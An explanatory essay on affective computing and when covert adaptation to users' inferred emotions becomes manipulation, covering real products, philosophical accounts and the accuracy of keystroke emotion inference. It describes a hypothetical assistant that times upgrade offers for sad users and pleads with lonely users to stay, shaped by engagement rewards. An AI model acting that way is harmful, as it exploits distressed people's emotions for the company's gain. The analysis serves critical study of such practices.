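# Covert adaptation to users' inferred emotions, and how it can become manipulation

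## What it means for software to adapt to a user's emotions

Some software estimates how its user feels and changes its behaviour accordingly. The estimate can come from typing rhythm, choice of words, tone of voice or bodily signals such as heart rate. The software can then adjust anything it controls, such as by giving a gentler reply, setting an easier exercise, playing a different song or offering a discount tonight instead of tomorrow. Researchers call the wider field affective computing, after "affect", psychologists' word for emotional state. Estimating that state from signals is called affect inference.

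Adaptation is covert when a system changes its behaviour according to the user's inferred emotion and nobody has told the user, which is often the case. This is not sinister in itself, and a good nurse does something similar all day. But nurses aren't paid by the minute of conversation, while some software makers earn more the longer people stay. Anyone examining such a product therefore has to ask what the adaptation is for, as well as whether it happens.

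### Where the idea came from, and the case for it

The term "affective computing" dates from 1995, when *Affective Computing*, a technical report by Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab, defined the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Picard published a book with the same title in 1997. By her 2010 retrospective, also called *Affective Computing*, the wording had become "deliberately influences".

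Picard's best example is a computer piano tutor that reads the pupil's face and body as well as the notes. It offers harder exercises to a pupil who is interested, and it slows down and encourages one who is frustrated and making many errors. Distress without playing errors is harder to interpret. The pupil might be moved by a requiem or bothered by a stuck piano key, and the tutor may need to ask. Picard wrote that responding to these emotions matters because frustration usually comes before quitting, and the best human teachers know how to redirect a pupil at that point.

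A subscription business would also like to know which customers are about to quit. It could use the same sensing, and perhaps even the same encouraging reply, but its aim is to keep the pupil paying, which does not always help the pupil learn the piano. Discussing whether a machine could induce an emotion in someone, Picard wrote of "potentially harmful mind and mood control" that could also be beneficial, depending partly on people's goals in using it.

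Tutoring and accessibility are two of the four benefits that supporters usually cite. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy thesis from Leiden, observes that nearly all research on emotion recognition is premised on helping people who cannot express or recognise emotions because of conditions such as Parkinson's disease, dementia or autism. Brodsky, in *The workplace learns to feel*, an article for IBM, describes the Autism Glass Project, a wearable device that helps children recognise emotions in real time.

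Another benefit is crisis detection. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach its model to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. It also reports a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's own standard. The last benefit is calmer service, such as a helpline that detects when a caller is losing patience and apologises.

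These are real benefits, but most of them do not depend on secrecy. A device like Autism Glass informs its wearer about other people's emotions, so it hardly adapts to the user. Tutoring software can tell students that it watches for frustration. Some of the early MIT work even gave users control of the signal. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* describes systems that give people new ways to communicate emotion to a computer, including by reporting it themselves. Crisis detection is a harder case, because telling people that the software is watching for distress could plausibly change what a distressed person is willing to type. The person who benefits is also not always the person whose emotions the software reads. One of the workplace tools that Brodsky describes would flag signs of exhaustion across several teams and alert a manager.

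### The loop, step by step

A hypothetical company sells a text and voice assistant by subscription and also earns money from the time people spend in the app. It has one million users, and at any given moment 10% of them, or 100,000 people, are distressed. One of them opens the app at one in the morning and slowly types "never mind, it's fine", deleting half of it twice.

The assistant first captures a signal, in this case the user's words, pauses and deletions, and the time of day. In voice mode, the signal would include pitch, loudness and pace. Prégent notes that some developers now also count mouse movements, keystrokes and rises or falls in app activity as emotional expressions.

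Next the assistant estimates the user's emotional state, which might be expressed as a category, such as sadness or anger, or as a position on two scales, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant the state is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Anger and gloom both have low valence, but anger has higher arousal. The estimate is a guess, because the software cannot measure the emotion itself. Picard used "recognizing emotions" to mean measuring behaviour that corresponds, with high probability, to an underlying emotion.

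She illustrated the idea with a hidden Markov model. In the model, a person is always in one of a few hidden states (interest, distress and joy in her diagram) and moves between them with certain probabilities. Each state makes certain observations more likely, such as a particular inflection of the voice. The software infers the sequence of states that best explains the observations.

Suppose distressed users are three times as likely as other users to type a message slowly and with many deletions. If the assistant initially estimates a 10% chance that a user is distressed, such a message should raise its estimate to 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 25%. Even so, three out of four users who type this way are not distressed.

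To learn which signals go with which states, developers need ground truth, the labels they score estimates against. Careful hand-labelling can provide it for pictures of dogs. Prégent argues that emotions have no genuine ground truth because nobody has direct access to them, so developers rely on annotators' judgements, people's own reports, or proxy metrics such as engagement. Engagement, which is use measured in minutes, messages, return visits or renewals, is an especially suspect label. If a developer labels users as content because they stayed, no later test on that data can separate being content from staying.

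In the third step, the system applies its adaptation policy, the rule that determines what it does in response to the estimated state. An employee may have written a rule that shortens the reply and offers a helpline number if the estimate of distress passes 60%. Or a training process may have produced the rule, in which case possibly nobody at the company can state it.

The company then measures an outcome. It could ask the user the next morning whether the conversation helped, but it is much easier to check whether the user sent another message, how long the session lasted and whether the subscription renewed, because the app already records all of that.

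Finally, the outcome is used to train or tune the policy. In an April 2024 announcement, the New York start-up Hume said its voice interface was trained on human reactions to optimise for expressions like happiness and satisfaction, and that it "continuously learns from users' reactions" (Hume, 2024).

The last step matters most for anyone examining a product. It makes the assistant treat distressed people in whatever way happened to raise the measured number, rather than in a way that somebody chose and that an examiner can ask them to explain.

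Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. Suppose 100,000 of a company's one million users are distressed, and a new policy leaves them 5 points worse off on some scale of wellbeing while leaving everyone else 1 point better off. The average rises by 0.4 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5), so the company's dashboard shows an improvement even though the distressed users are doing worse.

### Explicit and implicit inference

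Developers can build the estimating step in two ways. One is explicit inference, in which a separate classifier produces a label or score that other parts of the system read. Hume's interface worked roughly like this. According to its documentation, *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, the interface sent developers a transcript of each user message along with measures of vocal expression.

Displaying scores of this kind lets outsiders catch mistakes and argue about their causes. In AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, the reporter scowled at a laptop and said "I love you" with as much hostility as possible. The screen showed the maximum score of 1 for love and scores above 0.6 for both adoration and romance, and the voice thanked the reporter for the kind words. The reporter suspected that the model was giving more weight to the words than to the tone. Hume's chief executive, Alan Cowen, replied that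 the model had probably never encountered "I love you" said in that tone.

Implicit inference produces no such numbers. A large language or speech model learns from large amounts of human communication, in which people answer a curt message differently from a tearful one. A model that learns to produce fitting replies will tend to learn that difference whether or not its developers intended it, and it does not need a component labelled "sadness" to do so.

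Google has offered developers a form of emotional adaptation called Affective Dialog. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes it as a setting under which the model itself tries to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API*, a guide for developers who build on Google's models, lists the setting as off by default and unsupported on Gemini 3.1 models. An auditor can ask whether a developer has turned the setting on. However, a model without the setting could still respond to tone, and developers would have no way to turn that off.

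Implicit inference is much harder to examine because the auditor has no log of scores to read, no estimates to check against ground truth, and no threshold at which the behaviour changes. The same computation estimates the user's emotion and determines the response, so nobody can disable one and keep the other, and the company's engineers can truthfully say that they never built an emotion detector.

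Asking the model is not much help either. Prégent recounts that at an OpenAI event in May 2024, ChatGPT was asked to look at a researcher's face and described him as "happy and cheerful". That shows the model could name a mood on request, but not whether mood shaped any of its other replies. The only remaining evidence is behavioural, and it comes from comparing the model's replies to the same request made in a calm voice and then in an upset one.

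Real products can mix the two designs. Hume described its model of vocal tone as integrated with its speech-language model, so more than the scores developers saw may have influenced the reply. The invented assistant could use either design or both.

### What companies have patented, advertised and used

Patents are the weakest evidence that a company does any of this. *Augmenting Text Messages With Emotion Information* (Donohue, 2017), a patent application Facebook filed in November 2015, describes a messaging app that predicts the sender's emotion from typing speed, touch pressure, the phone's movement, the message's words and the sender's location. The app looks up the emotion in a table and reformats the text to match. Fast typing pulls the letters together and slow typing spreads them apart. The purpose is fairly benign, since the formatting is meant to help the recipient understand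 the sender's mood.

Spotify obtained a patent, *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021), with an application date of February 2018 and a publication date of 12 January 2021. *Spotify working on algorithm that knows when you're sad or angry* (Smith, 2021) reported that the method would use intonation, stress and rhythm to class a speaker as happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral, and recommend content accordingly.

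The digital rights group Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the technology. Spotify (2021) answered that it had never implemented the invention in any product, had no plans to, and did not always patent things with the intention of building them. That last point is fair. A coalition of more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations then asked Spotify to commit publicly never to use, license or sell the technology (Access Now, *Dear Spotify*, 2021). The patent was granted, and as of April 2021 Spotify denied any use of it.

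Hume advertised its interface to developers as a voice that answers frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy, and suggested it for customer service and personal AI, among other uses. Cowen told the AOL reporter that developers could deploy it only for supported uses, and the associated ethics guidelines listed "optimising for user engagement" as unsupported. Hume said access would end on 13 November 2026. The advertising does not establish how each customer used the interface.

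ChatGPT is a confirmed case because OpenAI itself described the practice. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer. The announcement, as Reece (2025) quotes it, gave "signs of acute distress" as an example and said the switch would happen regardless of which model the person had selected.

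The trigger soon appeared to be broader than that. The Decoder reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a router under test that activates when a conversation turns to "sensitive or emotional topics". It worked message by message, and became apparent only if the user asked the model about it. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* said it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to activate the router.

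Whether this was covert depends on whether publishing a blog post counts as telling users. Many users presumably never read OpenAI's post, and the conversation itself carried no notice. The aim was still protective, so knowing that an adaptation is covert isn't enough to tell whether it does harm.

Besides using the router, OpenAI had by late October 2025 updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, so its replies can adapt without a change of model that a user could notice. OpenAI has since described "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant context from earlier conversations into later ones in rare, high-risk situations, so a reply can depend on something the user wrote in another conversation.

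The most disputed case involves advertising. In 2017 The Australian obtained a leaked 23-page Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described algorithms that infer when young people feel "defeated", "anxious" or "useless" from what they post and whom they interact with. Advertisers could then reach users as young as 14 when they needed "a confidence boost".

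Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* confirmed that the research existed, that it had bypassed the company's normal review process, and that the company had shared it with an advertiser. Facebook said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, that nobody had used the analysis to target ads, and that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state.

*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025) contradicts this. Wynn-Williams, who had worked on Facebook's policy team, told a US Senate subcommittee that emotional targeting was "widespread" throughout her years there. She said the company identified when teenagers were in a fragile state and sold access to them. Her account carries some weight because she worked inside the company, but the documents she cites add less support. One is marketing research from 2016 on how brands can tap into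 emotions, and the other is a patent application on inferring personality traits, including emotional stability. Neither shows an advertisement reaching a teenager because of an estimated mood.

So the research is confirmed, but the targeting is not. Both sides may be describing the same system. An advertising system that learns from clicks could learn on its own to target unhappy teenagers, even if Facebook never offered advertisers "unhappy" as a targeting option. That would be implicit inference, and a denial that covers only targeting tools would not rule it out. Records of which ads went to whom, and on what signals, would largely settle the matter, but only the company could produce them.

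## Deciding when adaptation becomes manipulation

An examiner who finds covert adaptation in a product still has to decide whether it is manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that this distinction leaves open whether all other forms of influence are manipulation. Emotional adaptation is nearly always one of these other forms, because a change of tone or timing is neither an argument nor a threat.

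Suppose the invented assistant has these four features:

- **The slower voice.** A caller is panicking because she has just sent money to a scammer. The assistant slows its speech and gives her one instruction at a time.
- **The easier exercises.** A pupil learning algebra makes five mistakes in a row and starts typing in angry bursts. The assistant switches to easier problems without mentioning it.
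- **The timed offer.** The assistant holds back its offer of a more expensive plan until it estimates that the user is sad, because sad users accept more often.
- **The plea to stay.** A user who lives alone types "good night". The assistant replies that it will miss her and asks whether she really has to go.

Most people would probably accept the slower voice and the easier exercises, but dislike the timed offer and the plea. A good criterion should account for this difference and also rule out a bad version of the algebra tutor, which could look the same to an observer as the acceptable one.

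### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

The timed offer fits the definition well. The user sees an ordinary offer and doesn't know that it came tonight because she is sad. The slower voice is just as hidden, but it relieves the caller's panic instead of exploiting it. Both parts of the definition are necessary, because if being hidden were enough, the slower voice and most tact would count as manipulation.

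It is less clear what has to be hidden, since nobody knows everything that influences them. Defenders of this account sensibly answer that it depends on whether people's ordinary assumptions about why something is happening are roughly right. A smoker doesn't need to understand the psychology of disgust to know why there is a diseased lung on the cigarette packet. But if brewers had secretly bribed officials to put it there, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden.

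The algebra pupil presumably assumes that the problems got easier to help them. If that is the reason, very little is hidden. But if the problems got easier because pupils who fail tend to cancel, the pupil is wrong about something important.

### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine whose three levers are belief, desire and emotion. Each has its ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them.

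Some of Noggle's examples resemble the assistant's features. In one, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will lead her to give his preference more weight than it deserves. The assistant's plea to stay works in much the same way, leading the user to give their bedtime less weight than it deserves. In another example, Satan tempts the fasting Christ by reminding him of his hunger. Satan didn't cause the hunger, so the company can't defend the timed offer by saying that it didn't make the user sad.

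Noggle would not object to the slower voice, because it moves the caller towards a state that suits her situation. He calls this "non-rational counselling", as when a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement. The easier exercises are also counselling if the designers think the pupil's frustration is getting in the way of learning, but they are manipulation if the designers think the pupil ought to persevere and make the work easier anyway to save a subscription.

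Whether an adaptation is manipulative therefore depends on what its designers were trying to do, and Noggle admits that this is hard to find out. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, an observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that society should discourage manipulation through people's own consciences rather than through blame or punishment. A company's intent is somewhat easier to judge, because companies write down their aims more often than individuals do. A planning document, or the success measure chosen for an experiment, is decent evidence of what a team wanted.

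Noggle's account also has a loophole. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser does not manipulate people, even if the advertiser is wrong about what is good for them. By that standard, a team that honestly believed lonely users were better off chatting past midnight would not be manipulating them. This is a problem for regulators, since people easily believe such things when it is profitable to. Noggle's more recent definition, in the 2025 book *Manipulation*, may help a little. It defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes, so the examiner can look for evidence in the user as well as in the company's files.

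### Not caring whether the user understands

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk thinks it is misguided to look for a bad intention. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because that wins elections. Klenk considers this manipulation, even though the arguments mislead nobody, because the politician doesn't care whether voters see the reasons for protecting the environment.

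On this account, people manipulate others when revealing reasons is not why they chose their method. A method reveals reasons if it helps the other person recognise and respond to the reasons that apply to them. In Klenk's counterfactual version, someone who influences others properly would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons.

The idea suits software whose makers choose its behaviour by results. Suppose a company tests two replies to "good night". Reminding the user of a form she had asked for help with today keeps 4 users in 100 talking, while the plea keeps 11, so the company ships the plea. Its staff may not have meant any harm, but they dropped a reply that gave the user a reason to stay because another reply worked better.

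Emotional methods can pass this test, because Klenk allows that feelings can help people respond to reasons. The slower voice passes if the company chose it because calmer callers understand their situation better. Klenk's closest case to the easier exercises is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are likely to reach for it, which Klenk regards as manipulation even though it benefits the pupils. By the same reasoning, silently making exercises easier is manipulation even when it is good teaching, unless the easier problem helps the pupil see which step keeps going wrong.

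Klenk can accept this because, on this account, manipulation is not necessarily wrong. Parents manipulate small children and lovers manipulate each other, often blamelessly. The account is consistent, but it makes the label "manipulation" less useful to a regulator, who would still need a separate argument for stopping the practice.

### An account built for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It does not settle on one definition.

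A system has an incentive to influence users if doing so increases its reward in training. An examiner can look for one by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path from the system's action to its reward runs through the user's state. If the company rewards long sessions, there is such a path for the plea:

message → guilt → user stays → longer session → more reward

However, an incentive does not prove manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs, and would be useless without that incentive.

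A system has intent, in this sense, if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to exclude accidents. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

Under one definition they review, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. A user who buys the upgrade while sad and regrets it by morning is probably worse off, while one who would have bought it anyway and likes it is not. Harm therefore varies from user to user, and measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues ask what the "absence" of a recommender system would mean, since it could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. The choice is easier for an examiner of the assistant, because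 the natural comparison is the same assistant with the emotional adaptation turned off. But someone still has to decide which changes in a person count as harmful.

The table gives the verdict on each feature under each account.

| Feature | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Indifference to reasons | Four ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower voice | No, because it exploits nothing | No, if the aim is calm | No, if the aim is clearer thinking | Covert, but no obvious harm |
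| Easier exercises | Only if the pupil is wrong about the purpose | Only if the designers think the pupil should persevere | Yes, unless they help the pupil see the mistake | Clear incentive; harm depends on what the pupil learns |
| Timed offer | Yes | Yes, if the designers think sadness is a poor reason to buy | Yes | Incentive and covertness are clear; harm varies by user |
| Plea to stay | Doubtful, because the plea is in plain view | Yes, unless the designers sincerely think she should stay | Yes | Clear incentive, partial covertness, likely harm |

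The accounts agree fairly well on the slower voice and the timed offer, but they disagree about the plea because of secrecy and about the exercises because of purpose.

### The objection from ordinary empathy

People often read each other's moods and adjust without saying so. A friend who hears that something is wrong puts off asking for a favour, and a parent waits for a good moment to mention homework. Announcing these adjustments would be strange, and sometimes unkind. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation itself is not inherently bad and acts as a "lubricant" of social frictions. If people may do all this silently, one could argue that software may too.

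Much of this is right. It is a good argument against treating every silent response to emotion as manipulation, and a good defence of the slower voice. But software differs from a friend in ways that may matter.

Scale is a good reason to inspect the assistant before inspecting salespeople, but it does not determine what counts as manipulation. A salesperson who times pitches to exploit customers' distress might reach twenty people a day, while the assistant has 100,000 distressed users at any given moment. Reaching more people does not change what kind of act something is. If calming one caller is kind, calming 100,000 is kind too. Scale does change how the behaviour develops, because the company can test twenty goodbye messages on 5,000 users each and keep whichever holds people longest, which no friend can do.

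Friends can also read each other. When one softens her voice, the other usually notices and can ask why or tell her to stop. But the assistant's user cannot see its estimate of her mood, its record of her earlier bad nights, or what the company rewards it for. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that this matters because emotions help people work out what to do, so a system that can both recognise and induce emotions can interfere with that process. Farina claims only that this is possible for some people in some cases, which seems right.

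Therapists know far more about their patients than their patients know about them, but few people call therapy manipulation for that reason. People accept the imbalance because the therapist has a duty to act in the patient's interest. The imbalance makes exploitation easier to carry out and harder to notice, but whether it happens depends on what the better-informed party wants.

The best reply to the objection seems to be that interests can conflict. People do not accept silent mood-reading from everyone, though the objection assumes that they accept it from one another. Few would defend an estate agent who waited until a widow was in tears before naming a price. People object to both the agent and the timed offer because of conflicting interests, so judging software by human standards makes the timed offer look worse.

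This reply is limited too, since almost every business has interests that differ from its customers'. A company that calms its callers may well keep more of them, and there is nothing wrong with that. The examiner should look for situations where the two interests conflict. For instance, some frustrated pupils would learn more if they struggled for another five minutes, even though a few of them would cancel. If the tutor lets those pupils struggle, it is probably adapting to help them learn, but if it eases off for them as well, it is probably adapting to keep them subscribed.

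### Whether it has to be secret

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because an influence people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't.

The plea to stay is a problem for the hidden-influence account, because the user can see that the assistant is pleading. She may recognise the guilt trip, resent it, and still stay for another half hour. Calling that coercion seems wrong, because she could close the app with one tap. Defenders of the account could reply that she simply acted on a bad reason. That may be true, but the company supplied the reason and chose it because it works on lonely people, and an examiner's job is to find choices like that. Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt, and Noggle observes that playing on people's emotions can succeed even when they are quite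 aware of it.

Part of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. The user can see the plea, but it looks like affection, and its objective of a longer session is hidden.

A disclosed adaptation can therefore still be manipulative. Suppose the settings page reads, "The assistant adapts to your mood to support you better." Users learn that the assistant estimates their mood, but not that it uses the estimate to time sales offers. Farina includes among the problem cases those in which users know that emotion recognition is happening but not what it is for. An honest notice would read, "We offer you upgrades when you seem sad, because you are more likely to buy." Some people might even agree to that if they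 were cheerful when they signed up. Their consent probably doesn't cover an offer made when they are sad, because the offer works by reaching them in a different state from the one in which they agreed.

Knowing the truth may not be enough to protect users. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Machines*, note that even fully aware users can form deep emotional attachments to AI agents, and Smith and colleagues note that disclosure alone does not reliably protect people from biased influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the law, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires. That seems about right. Secrecy is a reason to examine an adaptation more closely, but a company cannot clear itself by publishing a notice, and an undisclosed adaptation may be acceptable.

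### Whether software without intentions can manipulate

Noggle (1996) holds that manipulation requires someone who intends to lead another person astray. If a training process produced the plea and no employee asked for it, there may be no such person. Jongepier and Klenk's survey of the field leaves open whether manipulation must be intentional. Klenk's own account allows for unintentional manipulation, since people can be careless without planning to be.

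The examiner does not have to settle whether machines have minds. Carroll and colleagues say that their notion of intent makes no claim about a system's theory of mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build. They want to distinguish systematic behavior from flukes. A system trying out random replies might produce one pleading message and never repeat it, but an assistant that pleads with lonely users night after night, and pleads less with everyone else, is behaving systematically.

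They also describe investigating such a pattern by changing what the behaviour achieves and checking whether the system adapts. Suppose the company retrains the assistant without rewarding minutes spent after eleven at night. If the late pleas disappear, the assistant was probably making them to keep users on longer. If they continue, it may have learned them by imitating people in its training data, and the examiner should look there instead.

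If a company's team discovers the pattern, sees that it raises renewals and leaves it running, the company has made a choice, whatever one thinks about the software. Leaving it running would be careless in Klenk's sense, and it may well be intentional in Noggle's.

### The questions to ask

None of these accounts works alone as a test for a product, but together they suggest one. An adaptation is manipulative if it uses a person's emotional state to serve somebody else's goal, works by getting around the person's judgement, and does so in a way they would object to if they knew. This definition does not require harm, but harm determines how urgently someone should act. Legal tests differ from this one. The examiner can apply the definition by asking four questions about each adaptation.

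**Whose goal does the adaptation serve?** The answer should come from the measure the company used to choose or train the behaviour, not from how it describes the product. If the company's and user's goals usually coincide, the informative cases are the exceptions, such as when a pupil would gain from struggling a little longer.

One test is whether the user would object on learning of the adaptation and its purpose. "We slowed down because you sounded upset" is a complete explanation only if that is the real reason. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on a service, and asking afterwards whether they approve of a change it has produced in them. Asking in advance is probably safer, because a successful manipulation might also change the later answer. For example, if a user says at noon that she wants to be asleep by eleven, an examiner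 can compare that with her midnight sessions.

**Does the adaptation support reflection or bypass it?** Slowing the voice helps the panicking caller think more clearly, but the offer doesn't help the sad user do so, and the company is relying on that lack of clarity. A practical check is whether the adaptation would still work if the user waited until morning to decide, since a good reason to upgrade will still be good then.

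Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can cost people money and also threatens their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that the loss of autonomy needs to be tested empirically and can't be inferred just from calling a practice manipulative. The examiner should therefore measure financial harm and loss of autonomy separately, and measure both in the people whose emotions trigger the adaptation, because an average over all users can hide harm to a few.

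## Checking accuracy: typing and written words

A system that adapts to users' inferred emotions sometimes adapts to people who don't feel the emotion it inferred. If the invented assistant mistakes tiredness for sadness, its timed offer reaches tired people, and any harm falls on them instead. An examiner therefore has to know how often the estimates are right. Companies tend to give a single number, such as "84% accurate", which means very little until the examiner knows how it was measured.

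### What an accuracy figure depends on

Accuracy depends first on the ground truth, which could be the typist's own report, an observer's judgement or the task that researchers set, such as watching a sad film. A model trained on observers' labels learns to predict their judgements, which can be wrong about someone who hides her feelings well. Self-report is closest to what the assistant is supposed to estimate, but Unni, Gowda and Smeaton (2021), in *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability*, object that people tend to misreport their emotions. They instead used heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. They acknowledge that it can also reflect dehydration or illness, so it is hardly a cleaner measure of emotion.

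The examiner should also compare the figure with the accuracy of guessing. Random guessing is right 25% of the time with four equally common emotions and 50% of the time with two, so 78% is much more impressive with four emotions than with two. When some emotions are more common than others, the examiner should compare the figure with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 80% of messages come from calm people, software that always answers "calm" is 80% accurate even though it can't tell one emotion from another.

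When a model infers emotion from typing, it matters a great deal whether it was tested on people who weren't in its training data. Typing rhythm is distinctive enough that its main use in research has been to identify people. *Keystroke Dynamics* (Shadman, Wahab and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes a method that identified which of 64 students was typing, with up to 89.7% accuracy. If Anna is sad in most of her training samples, a model that can recognise her typing can label her new samples "sad" without detecting any emotion.

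The same survey describes a study that identified typists' gender with 95.6% accuracy, although men and women typed at almost the same average speed (373 and 376 milliseconds between keys). The data came from 75 volunteers, who supplied 248 log files, or about three each. The model may have found a real difference between men and women, but if volunteers' files were split between the training and test data, it could have scored well just by recognising the volunteers.

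A subject-independent test prevents this by using only people whose data wasn't used in training. A company could fairly object that its product learns each user's habits, so a test on familiar users is the realistic one. In that case, the company should train on data from a user's earlier weeks and test on later ones, and also report how well the product works on the day someone signs up.

Accuracy also depends on the setting. In a laboratory, researchers can induce one fairly strong emotion at a known moment, while everybody types the same text on the same keyboard. In daily life, people may be mildly annoyed, a bit hungry and typing on a bus. A good laboratory result shows that a signal can exist, but not that an assistant can detect it in everyday conditions.

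### Why most flagged users may not be distressed

The last thing to check is how common the emotion is. Suppose the assistant's classifier has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning it flags 70% of distressed users, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it leaves 80% of other users unflagged. The company has one million users, 100,000 of them distressed.

- The classifier flags 70,000 of the distressed users and misses the other 30,000.
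- It also flags 180,000 of the 900,000 users who are not distressed.

It therefore flags 250,000 people, or 25% of all users, and only 70,000 of them are distressed. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really are in the state, is 28%:

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28

The classifier classifies 790,000 users correctly, so the company can truthfully advertise 79% accuracy, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate.

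The result changes a lot with the share of users who are distressed, even though the classifier stays the same:

| Share of users distressed | Share of users flagged | Share of flagged users who are distressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45% | 78% |
| 30% | 35% | 60% |
| 10% | 25% | 28% |
| 2% | 21% | 7% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of distressed and calm people will get the result in the top row, and may expect 78% of flags to be right. After launch, when only 10% of users are distressed, 28% of flags are right. The 10% is invented for this example, and a real company would have to measure its own figure, perhaps by asking a random sample of users how they feel. That share would probably be higher at one in the morning than at noon, so the same flag would be more reliable at night.

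Real studies have the same problem. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* (Short, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether everyday typing and scrolling data could identify people whose symptoms got worse over six months. The data came from the phones of 1,072 people who had gone to an emergency department after a trauma such as a car crash. Pain got worse for 159 (23%) of the 692 people in that analysis. Depending on the measure, between 21% and 25% of the people flagged as getting worse did.

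The pain measures did about as well as flagging people at random. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 95% and 105%, and random flagging would give a total of 100%.

Short and colleagues are more optimistic. They take the high positive predictive values for recovery as a sign that typing might work as an initial screening tool. For pain, those values were between 75% and 79%, but 77% of the people recovered, so predicting recovery for everyone would have been right about as often.

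A company can still profit from a poor classifier, because showing an offer to the wrong person costs almost nothing. But a company with the classifier in the example could not honestly claim to know which of its users are distressed.

### What a keyboard records

Keyboard software can record when each key goes down and when it comes up. Hold time, also called dwell time, is how long a key stays down. Latency is the time from the press or release of one key to the press or release of the next, which gives four versions. With the two hold times, that makes six measurements for every pair of keys.

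In *Tapping into truth*, Braund, Bal and colleagues (2025) asked 895 Australian adolescents to copy a passage on their phones as quickly as possible for 30 seconds. The adolescents typically held a key for 79 milliseconds and took 221 milliseconds from one key press to the next. A developer can use the same keystroke record to calculate typing speed, find unusually long pauses, and count backspaces.

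Researchers use inconsistent terms for keystroke timing. Braund and colleagues use "latency" for the time from pressing one key to releasing the next, which averaged 302 milliseconds, while Shadman and colleagues use it for the time between two presses or two releases. In *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, a review of 74 studies, Ren, Chi and colleagues (2026) found that researchers also call the gap between keystrokes the inter-key interval, the inter-key delay or the flight time. An examiner comparing the "latency" of two products should first check that both companies measured the same interval.

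A long list of features can also be less informative than it looks. Braund and colleagues calculated five timing measures, but four were so closely correlated (above 0.9) that the team analysed only one of those four. Short and colleagues summarised 41 features in 23 ways each, which gave 943 variables. If none were related to a symptom, about 47 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Short and colleagues corrected for this and checked their findings on the second half of the data. An examiner should ask whether a vendor did the same.

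To build a classifier, a developer cuts the typing record into windows, such as one message or five minutes. For each window, the software calculates measures such as the average gap between key presses, the variation in those gaps and the share of backspaces, and usually compares them with the user's normal values. Suppose the user typing to the assistant at one in the morning normally averages 220 milliseconds between key presses, and her average varies between messages with a standard deviation of 30. Tonight she averages 280, two standard deviations slower than usual.

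The developer labels each window, for example with the user's answer to "how sad are you right now?", and trains a model to predict the label from the numbers. One common choice is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The model learns only that certain typing patterns, such as slow typing with many backspaces, tended to come with certain answers among the people in its training data.

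### The impressive results

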